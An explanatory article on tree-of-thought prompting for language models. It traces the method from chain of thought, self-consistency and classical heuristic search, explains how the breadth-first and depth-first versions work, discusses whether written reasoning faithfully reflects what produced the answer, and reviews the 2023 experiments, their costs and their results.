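# Tree-of-thought prompting: how it works and what its branches show about a model's reasoning

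## Step-by-step prompting and problem search before 2023

Tree-of-thought prompting uses a large language model to solve problems by search. The model writes several candidates for the next step, a scoring procedure rates the partial solutions, and a program drops the weak ones and has the model continue from the rest. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in May 2023. It combines prompting a model to write out its steps, which became common practice in 2022, with treating problem solving as search through a tree, which dates from the 1950s. Because the steps are in readable language, they look like a record of how the model got its answer, but they may not be one, even if the method works.

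### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. From the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, the program appends it, and the cycle repeats. For a prompt *x* and a reply of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product of these single choices:

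p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The selection rule can be greedy, always taking the most likely token, or it can sample, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. With sampling, the same prompt yields different replies on different runs, and every branching method depends on this variation.

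Each factor in the product is conditioned on all the tokens before it, so an early choice affects the probabilities of all later tokens. Suppose a model starts its reply to "Is 91 a prime number?" with "Yes", which is wrong because 91 is 7 × 13. The model cannot delete the word, and although it can write "actually, no" later, a justification of "yes" may well be the more likely continuation. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes ordinary generation as exploring a single path, on which a mistake near the start carries through to the end.

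### Chain of thought and the majority vote

A prompt that asks only for an answer makes the model commit to one within its first few tokens. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples into the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It replied 27 when the examples contained only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. A chain of thought is a sequence of written steps like this that comes before the answer.

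In a forerunner of this idea, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mostly for tasks involving programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to elicit a chain without worked examples.

Wei and colleagues also investigated why the chains helped. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering, which gave it extra tokens with no content. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no chain, so the gain seems to come from writing meaningful steps before the answer. These results are averages over a benchmark, so they don't show whether any particular answer followed from the steps above it. Wei and colleagues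 also read 50 chains that ended in correct answers. They found that 48 were sound, and that in the other two the answer was right by coincidence.

A single chain can still go wrong early. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains for the same question and returning the most frequent final answer. If the *m* chains end in answers a₁ … aₘ, the method returns

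arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where the sum runs over all *m* chains and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when chain *i* ends in answer *a*, and 0 otherwise. Take five invented chains for the apple question. Three subtract 20, add 6 and get 9. One forgets the apples that the cafeteria used and gets 29. One stops after the subtraction and gets 3. The count is three votes for 9 and one each for 29 and 3, so the method returns 9. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis was that correct chains tend to agree with each other while mistaken ones scatter. (When mistakes agree instead, the vote returns the mistake.)

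With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not apply directly to essays. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that chain. With a correction for length, accuracy was almost the same (74.1%), because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong chains. They concluded that, at least by this measure, the model could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones very well, which is a problem for methods that rely on a model to score its own work.

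### Problem solving as search

Self-consistency compares only finished solutions, so a chain with a mistake in its first line still continues to the end, and its answer counts as much as any other in the vote. The technique of stopping partway, comparing partial solutions and going back is much older.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon described the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. They estimated that their main exhaustive procedure would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes. The program was faster because it used heuristics, rules of thumb that point towards promising options without guaranteeing success. It attempted substitutions only in stored theorems that resembled the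 one it was trying to prove, about a tenth of the total. The three later presented a more general program in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959).

A small puzzle is enough to explain the vocabulary from this tradition. The goal is to get from 2 to 11 in three moves, where each move either adds 3 or doubles the number.

```
2
├── +3 → 5
│        ├── +3 → 8  → 11 or 16
│        └── ×2 → 10 → 13 or 20
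└── ×2 → 4
         ├── +3 → 7  → 10 or 14
         └── ×2 → 8  → 11 or 16
```

The two permitted moves are the operators. A state is the problem plus the steps taken so far on one path. The two 8s in the second column of results are therefore different states, even though the same moves are available from both. Branches are the alternative continuations from one state.

Breadth-first search works through the tree level by level, starting with 5 and 4, then all four states below them, then the last column. Depth-first search follows one path to the end before trying another. If it tries doubling first, it goes 2, 4, 8, 16. Because 16 is wrong, it backtracks, which means it returns to an earlier state, in this case 8, and adds 3 to reach 11.

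A search program can also keep only the best few states at each level and prune the rest, which means it doesn't explore them further. The number it keeps is the beam width, *b*. Suppose the heuristic is closeness to the target, 11. With *b* = 1, the program keeps 5 over 4, then 10 over 8. From 10 it can reach only 13 or 20, so it fails. With *b* = 2, it also keeps an 8, from which it reaches 11. The heuristic is sensible, but here it ranks 10 above the state that leads to the target.

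Pruning is hard to avoid because trees grow fast. In the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon explained that with *B* branches at every state, a tree of depth *D* grows as *B* to the power *D*. The puzzle has 2³ = 8 endpoints, but ten candidates at each of ten steps would give ten billion. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. They added that search can do better than chance only if solutions lie in some pattern and the searcher can detect it. In a tree of written thoughts, the evaluator, which scores the states, has to detect that pattern.

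### Faithfulness, causal dependence and disclosure

The Logic Theorist could print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried. Newell and colleagues compared the printout to a person thinking aloud, but added in a footnote that the machine's case is simpler because one can establish exactly how the printout corresponds to the internal processes. In a chain of thought, however, the network produces both the steps and the answer by predicting one token at a time, and nobody has built in a link between the steps and the underlying computation. Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but acknowledged that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open problem.

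Faithfulness is the extent to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask that a faithful text identify the causally important factors and relate them correctly, but not that it describe every internal operation. The two components that matter most for testing are causal dependence and disclosure. Causal dependence means that changing or removing a written step changes the answer. Disclosure means that the text mentions the considerations that influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues make finer distinctions, separating causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness (roughly, disclosure) and soundness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an ideal in which the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

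An invented example shows the two components separately. A user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, and adds, "I think it's 16:05." The correct time is 16:15.

Suppose the user's remark causes the model to reply that 95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:05. Without the remark, the model would have converted correctly. If an experimenter edits the step to read "1 hour 35 minutes" and lets the model continue, it answers 16:15. The answer depends causally on the written step, but the reply doesn't disclose that the remark caused the error in that step.

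Suppose the model writes that it is adopting the user's figure of 16:05, but also includes the same faulty conversion. If the experimenter corrects the conversion or deletes the whole passage, the answer stays at 16:05 because the user's remark is still in the prompt. The text includes the real influence on the answer, but the steps written there don't affect it.

Faithfulness is separate from correctness. If the user had guessed 16:15, the second model would have been right, but its arithmetic would still have played no part in the answer. And if a model receives no hint, makes a mistake in the conversion and answers 16:05, its chain is still faithful because it shows the mistake that led to the answer. The measurements in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) are consistent with this. Across mathematical and multi-hop questions (those that chain several facts together),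 its measure of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A benchmark score is therefore little guide to faithfulness, and a plausible chain does not establish it either.

### Two systems that branched in 2022

A year before tree-of-thought prompting, two groups built trees of written reasoning, partly because both distrusted single explanations.

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) read 100 of GPT-3's answers with explanations and found that often the explanation did not lead to the answer, the model called both a statement and its negation true, or it rejected an explanation it had written. Their method, named after Socrates' way of questioning, is designed to make use of these faults. For a statement such as "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", the model completes both "True, because" and "False, because". The program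 then asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. A branch stops if the two answers are consistent. Otherwise, the model generates reasons for and against the explanation, down to a depth of two. The program prunes branches that never reach a consistent explanation.

Each surviving endpoint gets a weight that measures the model's confidence in it. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for the explanation and 0.3 for its negation, the weight is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A small separate model classifies which explanations support or contradict each other. A logic solver then assigns true or false to every statement in the tree to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints. The value it assigns to the original statement is the final answer.

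The idea was that no single explanation can be trusted, but contradictions among many can expose the bad ones. On Com2Sense, a test of commonsense statements, the method's accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 61.4% for self-consistency with 20 samples. Going from one level of explanations to two raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.5%, and a third level added nothing. Replacing the separate judge with GPT-3's own probabilities lowered accuracy to 65.6%.

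The solver's verdict depends on the explanations in a way that anyone can recompute. But the explanations are rationalisations by design, since the model writes each one to justify a verdict already supplied in the prompt, and the belief weights come from probabilities that nothing in the tree explains. Sound explanations also did not guarantee correct answers. On a second benchmark, expert judges rated 42% of the accepted explanations fully factual for questions that the system got wrong.

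Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, restricted the input to each part of their system because they worried that a model may answer from associations stored in its weights while appearing to reason from the given facts. A selection model receives the question and a numbered list of facts and picks some by number, so it has almost no way to invent any. An inference model receives only the selected facts, without the question, and writes what follows from them. That conclusion is added to the list, and the two steps repeat. Another model decides when to stop, and on science questions it chooses the answer using only the last conclusion and the answer options. Because the selection model can pick different facts, the possible reasoning traces form a tree, which the system explores by beam search with a model trained to score partial traces.

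Search helped most on long problems, raising accuracy from 38.4% to 63.4% on logic puzzles that needed five steps. To check that answers came from the given facts, Creswell and Shanahan replaced those facts with ones from an unrelated problem. A system that relies on its stated premises should then do badly, and theirs, without search, got 9.4% of the science questions right. A comparison model that wrote a proof and then an answer still got 30% right. On the harder science questions, a less restricted system with the same kind of search was more accurate than theirs (76.2% to 72.9%), but it made up facts in 40% of problems, while theirs made up none.

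Creswell and Shanahan used "faithful" in their own sense, to describe a system whose computations mirror the definition of a valid argument. This design makes the answer depend causally, to a large degree, on the written conclusions, which it has to pass through. It does less to ensure disclosure, because the selection model receives the question and nothing prevents it from favouring an answer at the outset and picking facts that lead there. The trace would then be a valid argument but would omit the reason for selecting it.

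## May 2023: how tree-of-thought prompting works

Creswell and Shanahan trained a model to score partial traces and used it to guide their search. Yao and colleagues instead used one unmodified model (GPT-4 in the experiments) both to write the candidate thoughts and to judge the resulting states. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of problem has to decide what counts as a thought, how the model generates candidates, how it evaluates states, and which search algorithm the program follows.

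### Splitting the problem into thoughts

Yao and colleagues write a state as

s = [x, z₁ … zᵢ]

where *x* is the problem and z₁ … zᵢ are the thoughts on one path so far. The root of the tree is the problem alone, and each new thought zᵢ₊₁ extends a state by one step. An ordinary chain of thought has the same form, but the model writes it in one go and nothing fixes where one step ends and the next begins. A search program needs those boundaries, because it can compare alternatives only at points where it stops the model.

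The right size for a thought depends on the task. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number once, to make 24. A thought is one equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4. In 5 × 5 crosswords, a thought is a word to fill in. In a creative writing task, the model writes four paragraphs, each ending with one of four given sentences, and a thought is a short plan for the passage.

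A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce several different, promising alternatives. A whole book is too big, since the model would seldom write a coherent one. A thought also has to be large enough to judge. An evaluator couldn't judge the single token "13", because every solution to a puzzle containing 13 uses it somewhere. After "13 − 9 = 4", the evaluator can consider whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. If a thought were a complete solution, the tree would have only one level and the program would only choose among finished answers.

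People make this choice in advance, which builds some knowledge of the problem into the system. Each equation in the Game of 24 merges two numbers into one, so four numbers always take three steps. Many problems lack such a regular structure, so someone has to find a workable unit before the search can start.

### Generating candidates

From a given state, the generator produces *k* candidates for the next thought. One option is independent sampling, in which the program sends the same prompt *k* times and relies on the model's randomness for variety:

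z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ p(zᵢ₊₁ | x, z₁ … zᵢ), for j = 1 … k

The sign ~ means "drawn from". No candidate influences another. The alternative, which Yao and colleagues call proposing, asks for a list of candidates in one call. Each item is conditioned on the items above it, so the model can avoid repeating itself.

They recommend independent sampling when thoughts are long and varied, since two separately written plans will rarely match. When a thought is only a word or a line, independent samples tend to duplicate each other, and a list works better. Sharon cautions that models trained to be helpful assistants tend to settle on a few high-probability options, so a list often varies less in meaning than independent samples do.

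Lists can also contain duplicates. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial that rebuilds the method from the original prompts, shows complete runs of GPT-4 on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8. In one run, the model listed eight first moves, but only four were different, and each appeared twice with the remaining numbers in a different order. The list left out other legal moves, such as 8 + 1 = 9. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined in up to six ways, so there are up to 36 possible first moves. The evaluator can't judge moves that the generator omits, so the generator also narrows the search.

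### Evaluating states

Older search programs used heuristics that people wrote, as in the chess machine Deep Blue, or that a system learned from data, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Yao and colleagues instead had the language model reason about each state in words. They argue that this can be more flexible than fixed rules and needs less data than training a scorer. The model's judgements only have to be good enough to help the search.

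The model can rate each state separately, giving it a number from 1 to 10 or a verdict. In the Game of 24, the verdicts are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". The model chooses one by trying a few combinations of the remaining numbers and applying some common sense, for instance that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. The program collects three verdicts per state. As Hugging Face explains, the code counts 20 points for "sure", 1 for the middle verdict (worded as "likely" in the prompt) and 0.001 for "impossible", and adds them up. With these ad hoc weights, a state's score can range from 0.003 to 60.

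The model can also vote by comparing all the candidate states in one prompt and naming the best one. The program repeats the vote and counts the results, much as self-consistency does with final answers. In the creative writing task, the model writes five plans and votes five times, and the program keeps the plan with the most votes. The model then writes five passages from that plan and votes five more times, which makes twenty replies.

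Scoring each state separately suits problems where the model can test a state against a definite goal. Voting suits qualities such as coherence, which are easier to compare than to score in isolation. However, a vote always produces a winner, even when every candidate is hopeless, so a program that must detect when to abandon a branch has to score states separately.

### The breadth-first algorithm

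The breadth-first version builds the tree to a depth of *T* thoughts and keeps *b* states at each level.

1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For each state in the set, ask the generator for *k* next thoughts, and append each one to a copy of that state. From *b* states, this gives up to *b* × *k* new ones.
3. Have the evaluator score all the new states.
4. Keep the *b* states with the highest scores and prune the rest.
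5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the paths contain *T* thoughts.
6. Take the state with the highest score and ask the model to write the final answer from it.

A full breadth-first search would keep every state, so this is really a beam search with beam width *b*. It never backtracks, so if the evaluator wrongly rejects a good state, the search succeeds only if another surviving state also leads to a solution. A larger *b* makes that more likely but costs more calls. If the generator proposes lists and the evaluator gives *e* verdicts per state, the search needs

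1 + (T − 1)b calls to the generator, and up to e × k × (1 + (T − 1)b) verdicts,

plus one call for the final answer. With the Game of 24 settings (*T* = 3, *b* = 5 and *e* = 3) and lists of eight candidates, that comes to 11 generator calls and up to 264 verdicts. An ordinary chain of thought takes one call.

Simpler prompting methods are special cases of tree-of-thought. With *k* = 1 and *b* = 1, each step has only one candidate, so the tree is a chain of thought. Self-consistency is a tree that branches only at the root and has no evaluator for intermediate steps.

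### The depth-first algorithm

Instead of a beam width, the depth-first version has a threshold, v_th, that a state's score must exceed. At each state, it does the following:

1. If the path already contains *T* thoughts, ask the model for a final answer and record it.
2. Otherwise, ask the generator for *k* next thoughts and sort them, with the most promising first.
3. Score the state that the first candidate leads to.
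4. If the score is above the threshold, move to that state and start again from step 1. If not, prune it.
5. When that branch is finished, try the next candidate. When there are none left, go back to the parent state.

Step 5 is backtracking. Yao and colleagues used this version only for the crosswords, which take five to ten thoughts, while their other two tasks take at most three.

A beam width of *b* keeps the best *b* states, however bad they are. In Hugging Face's breadth-first run, only two of the 23 states at the second level scored above 0.003, so the program kept three hopeless ones to fill its beam of five. A threshold would have removed those three, but it can also remove every good state.

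This nearly happened when the tutorial applied depth-first search to the same puzzle, with a threshold of 3. After 1 + 1 = 2, the remaining numbers are 1, 2 and 8, which can make 24 as (1 + 2) × 8. The evaluator returned "likely" twice and "impossible" once, for a total score of 2.001, so the program pruned the state. The search succeeded only because the generator had listed the same move again, with the remaining numbers written as 2, 1, 8, and this version scored 21.001.

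### A worked example: 4, 9, 10 and 13

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. This is part of the tree, with the correct verdict for each state that still needs a move:

```
4, 9, 10, 13
├── 13 − 9 = 4    (left: 4, 4, 10)     sure
│   ├── 10 − 4 = 6    (left: 4, 6)     sure
│   │   └── 4 × 6 = 24    (left: 24)
│   └── 4 + 4 = 8     (left: 8, 10)    impossible
└── 4 + 9 = 13    (left: 10, 13, 13)   impossible
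```

The program first sends the model a prompt with one worked example, which lists eight possible next steps for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14. The prompt then gives the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model returns a list of equations, each followed by the numbers that remain. Suppose the list includes 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 + 9 = 13.

The program then has the model evaluate each set of remaining numbers. For 4, 4 and 10, the model can find that (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, so its verdict is "sure". If it returns that verdict all three times, the set scores 60. For 10, 13 and 13, the model in the illustration tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, and concludes that the numbers are too big. The verdict is right, since no combination of the three numbers makes 24, although two failed attempts don't prove it. Three such verdicts give a score of 0.003, and the program prunes the set if at least five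 others score higher.

At the second level, the program prompts the model for moves from 4, 4 and 10. Only 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, leads to a solution. At the third level, the model proposes 4 × 6 = 24. The program then sends the original numbers and all three equations back to the model, which combines them into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The prompts that Hugging Face reproduces show what the model sees in each kind of call:

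| Call | What the model receives | What it returns | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | One worked example and the remaining numbers | A list of equations, each with the numbers left | Once at the first level, then once per surviving state that has not reached 24 |
| Value | Eight worked examples and the remaining numbers | A few attempts, then "sure", "likely" or "impossible" | Three times per candidate state |
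| Answer | Five worked examples, the original numbers and the equations on the path | One complete equation | Once per surviving path that has reached 24 |
| Check | Six worked examples, the original numbers and the complete equation | "Sure" or "impossible" | Three times per answer |

The code treats the answer as a fourth level of the tree. At that level, it requests an answer for every surviving path that has reached 24 and sends the propose prompt again for those that ended on any other number. The tutorial's breadth-first run on 1, 1, 1 and 8 took 16 generator calls and produced 69 states, which required 207 verdicts at three per state.

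The worked example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the model, because the prompts already contain much of the solution. One of the eight examples in the value prompt is the set 4, 4 and 10, labeled "sure". The answer prompt contains the original puzzle with a different solution, 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)), and the check prompt lists (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) as a correct answer. Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 relatively hard games, and it solved 74% of them.

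### What the model does and what the program does

Sharon describes the model in this system as a stateless component, meaning that it keeps nothing from earlier calls and works only from the text the program puts into the prompt. The program stores the tree, writes prompts that don't mention it, converts the model's verdicts into scores and decides which states to expand.

The program does no arithmetic. It finds the numbers after the word "left" in each thought and pastes them into the next prompt. In Hugging Face's run, the model proposed 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 as a first move, although each step may combine only two numbers. The program accepted the move, and the state scored 60 because the evaluator was given only the remaining numbers, 3 and 8. The final equation from that path happened to be valid. On another path in the run, only the number 6 was left, so no move was possible, but the model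 still proposed 8 + 6 = 14, apparently taking the 8 from the worked example in the prompt.

The evaluator was unreliable too. Three states at the third level had only a 6 left, so the program sent the same value prompt for each. The scores were 0.003, 20.002 and 40.001, which means that in three of the nine verdicts the model was "sure" that a lone 6 could reach 24. Collecting several verdicts per state is meant to reduce this noise, but three is a small sample.

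The division of labour also affects how far the written steps reflect what produced the answer. A propose call in the Game of 24 receives only the remaining numbers, so the next equation can depend on the earlier ones only through those numbers. Replacing "13 − 9 = 4" with any other line that left 4, 4 and 10 would not change the next prompt. The design therefore guarantees that the remaining numbers have a causal role, a guarantee that the steps in an ordinary chain of thought lack. The rest of each line matters only when the model writes the final answer, and the model could ignore the earlier steps then because it can see the original puzzle again.

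The path also omits the evaluator's text that led the program to keep it. When the evaluator judged 4, 4 and 10, it could write out the rest of the solution, (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, but the program kept only the verdict. Anyone reading the three equations afterwards would assume that the model found the solution step by step, when an evaluator call may have found the rest of it after the first step. A complete log of the search would show this, but it would not explain why the model returned "sure" for a lone 6 on one call and "impossible" on another.

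### Long's checker and controller

*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) independently proposed a similar system in the same month. Long was concerned that language models don't check their steps as they write and cannot go back to revise them, so the system adds four modules to the model. A prompter writes the prompts, a checker tests each partial solution, a memory stores the conversation and the tree, and a controller decides when to backtrack.

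Long tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, in which each row and column of an *n* × *n* grid must contain every number from 1 to *n*. The prompter gives the model (GPT-3.5) the puzzle and the partly filled grid, and requests the next step in a fixed format that a program can read. The checker is ordinary code that applies the Sudoku rules. If the grid is complete and correct, the system returns it. Otherwise, the memory stores the result, and the controller goes back to the parent state if the grid breaks a rule or if the search has already explored more than five continuations of the current state. The system stops after 100 rounds.

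One of Long's examples is this grid:

```
3 _ _ 2
1 _ 3 _
_ 1 _ 3
4 _ _ 1
```

If the model writes a 3 in the second cell of the top row, the checker rejects the grid because that row already contains a 3. If the model writes a 4 in the second cell of the second row, nothing repeats and the checker accepts the grid. But that row now needs a 2 in its last cell, and the last column already has one, so the grid can no longer be completed. The controller still requests continuations from that grid until it reaches its limit, then goes back. Long acknowledged that the controller cannot detect whether a grid can still be completed, and suspected that this was why the solver ran out of rounds on one of the 4 × 4 puzzles.

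Unlike Yao and colleagues' evaluator, this checker is always right about whether a grid breaks the rules, and it needs no model calls. But it doesn't estimate how promising a valid grid is, so the system has no basis for ranking valid states. An evaluator that reasons in words can attempt that estimate, but it can also get simple facts wrong, as with the lone 6.

A checker can be written in code only if its rules can be stated exactly. For other problems, such as checking a mathematical proof, Long suggested training a neural network instead. Long also designed a controller that would use reinforcement learning to decide when to backtrack, based on the states it had recently visited. The Sudoku experiments used fixed rules for both tasks, so they tested neither idea.

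### A tree in a single prompt

Both systems need a program that calls the model many times, so someone typing into a chat window can't use them. Later that month, Hulbert published *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (2023), which adapts the idea to a single prompt. According to the project's description, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the prompt tells the model to imagine three experts answering a question. Each expert writes down one step of their thinking and shares it with the group before they all go on to the next step, and any expert who realises they are wrong leaves.

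Most parts of the method have a counterpart in the wording. The experts are the branches, their discussion is the evaluation, and leaving is the pruning. But the model writes the entire discussion as one continuous text, with no outside program involved. Each expert's step is conditioned on what the others have already written, so the three lines of thought are not independent. When the model writes that an expert leaves, that expert's mistaken steps remain in the text and can still influence every later token. In Long's system and that of Yao and colleagues, the program can leave a rejected branch out of later prompts.

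Nothing forces the model to follow the procedure, either. It may have all three experts agree from the start, or settle on an answer early and write a discussion that leads to it, and the reply would still look like a search. An external program's log at least records which states the program expanded and which it dropped, whereas with a single prompt the only evidence that the model compared alternatives is its own account.

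The prompt may still improve answers, if only because it makes the model write more intermediate steps. Hulbert's *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* reports that the prompt let ChatGPT 3.5 answer a question that previously only ChatGPT 4 could answer. This single example can't separate the effect of the imagined experts from that of the extra steps.

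## 2023: the first experiments, their gains and their costs

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested their method on three tasks that GPT-4 did badly when it wrote a single reply: the Game of 24, creative writing and small crosswords. The scores are a poor guide to how current models perform, since some have learned in training to search within their own reasoning. But later work still starts from these tests. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), for example, rebuilt the original Game of 24 search for its own experiments.

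### The Game of 24

The puzzles came from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them, and the test used games 901 to 1,000. The paper's code and data are in *tree of thought llm* (Yao, 2023), which lists human times of 10 to 11 seconds and solve rates between 75% and 95% for these games. The last game on the full list takes people about three and a half minutes, and only a fifth of them solve it.

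For comparison, GPT-4 also attempted each game from ordinary prompts with five worked examples. It gave the equation directly in 100 attempts and wrote three intermediate equations first in another 100.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer (average) | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought (average) | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to ten rounds of correction | 27% |
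| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, *b* = 1 | 45% |
| Tree, *b* = 5 | 74% |

Chain of thought did slightly worse than answering directly. In about 60% of the chains, the first equation left numbers that could no longer make 24. Its first few tokens, such as "4 + 9", had already determined this, but the model still wrote two more equations. Of the chains still solvable at that point, only about one in ten reached 24.

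With *b* = 1, the program keeps only one state at each step, yet it solved 45% of the games. So more than half of the tree's advantage over a chain came from listing several moves and checking what each one left before choosing one. Keeping five states added 29 percentage points, presumably because the program could then retain a good state that the evaluator had ranked second or third.

In the 49% result for the best of 100 chains, a game counts as solved if any of the hundred equations is correct, which assumes that someone can pick out the correct one. This is easy in the Game of 24, where the repository's scoring function needs only a few lines of code to compare the equation's numbers with the puzzle's and calculate the result. The correction method in the table also relied on such a check to tell the model when its answer was wrong. No such function exists for an essay. Majority voting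 among the chains solved only 9% of games. Correct equations were rare, and one solution can be written in several ways, which may have split its votes.

More sampling might not have helped much. If every chain had the same 4% chance of success on every game, at least one of the hundred chains would have been correct in about 98% of the games (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The actual figure was 49%, so the successes were concentrated in about half of the games, and GPT-4 failed all hundred attempts at each of the others.

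The meaning of the 74% is less clear. The search ends with up to five final answers per game. The released code scores them all and prints both the average share of correct answers and the share of games in which any answer is correct. Neither the code nor its documentation identifies which one is the 74%. The original experiment ran in a notebook, so the released script isn't exactly what produced the number. The figure is a whole percentage of 100 games, which suggests a count of games more than an average over five answers, but this is weak evidence. If any correct answer was enough, achieving the tree's score in practice would also require someone to pick out the right answer, though from up to five candidates instead of a hundred.

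A later run with the released code solved 69%. Yao attributes the drop to randomness in GPT-4's sampling. Five points either way is small compared with the gap between 74% and 4%, but it matters for some of the smaller differences below. One of the 100 test games, 4, 9, 10 and 13, also appears in the prompts with a solution. That affects the score by one point at most, and the ordinary prompts contained it too.

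### What a tree cost

On average, a tree generated about 5,500 tokens per game and cost $0.74, while a hundred chains generated 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47. The tree cost more despite generating fewer tokens because users also pay for prompt tokens, and the program sends a new prompt for every state it expands or evaluates.

Yao and colleagues list 1,400 prompt tokens per game for the tree, but that number looks wrong. At the prices in the repository ($0.06 per thousand generated tokens and $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens), the total would be $0.37, half the stated cost. With 14,000 prompt tokens it would be about $0.75, so the published figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The larger figure also fits the design better, since the program sends the long value prompt for dozens of states.

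One tree cost as much as about 157 chains, so the comparison with 100 chains slightly favours the tree. Yao and colleagues also plotted success against the number of states visited, and later studies compared trees and sampled chains at equal budgets. A single chain took about 67 tokens, and the tree took about 80 times as many. Yao and colleagues estimated that the method generally requires 5 to 100 times the generated tokens of a chain of thought, depending on the task and settings. They recommended it only for problems on which a chain of thought struggles, and suggested some savings, such as stopping as soon as the search finds a solution, which the version they tested did not do.

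### Swapping the generator and the evaluator

To find out which half of the system mattered more, Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role or both.

| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 generates** | 74% | 64% |
| **GPT-3.5 generates** | 31% | 19% |

Using a weaker model to generate thoughts lowered the score by 43 to 45 points, while using one to evaluate them lowered it by 10 to 12. Yao and colleagues concluded that generating thoughts was the bottleneck in this game, and that a cheaper model might do the evaluating. GPT-3.5 also needed three worked examples in the propose prompt, while GPT-4 needed one. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), which used the same set of puzzles, states a similar finding in its subtitle, *Larger Models Excel in Generation, Not Discrimination*.

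The generator's effect is too large to be chance. The evaluator's is harder to judge, because a ten-point drop is only twice the difference between two runs of the same system. The Game of 24 is also an easy test for an evaluator, because judging a state with two numbers left takes at most six short calculations, and a beam of five leaves room for error. A weak evaluator could do much more damage in a task like the crosswords, where a single wrong verdict ends a branch.

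### Creative writing

The four sentences that must end the paragraphs are unrelated, which makes it difficult to write something coherent around them. In one of the 100 inputs, they are about handstands, the smell of space (seared steak), a woman who switches to sign language when men she dislikes approach her, and how differently people perceive each other.

No program can check coherence, so GPT-4 rated each passage five times on a scale of 1 to 10, and Yao and colleagues averaged the ratings. Passages written directly scored 6.19, those written after a plan (chain of thought) scored 6.93, and those from the tree scored 7.56. When GPT-3.5 wrote the passages using the tree, they scored 6.62, above GPT-4 writing directly but below GPT-4 with a plan.

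GPT-4 wrote the passages, voted on them during the search and then scored the results. A search that keeps the passages GPT-4 votes for should score well when GPT-4 is also the judge, whether or not people would agree. To check the scores, some of the paper's authors compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. A split of 41 to 21 would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. However, the judges had a stake in the outcome, and the tree's passage won fewer than half the pairs.

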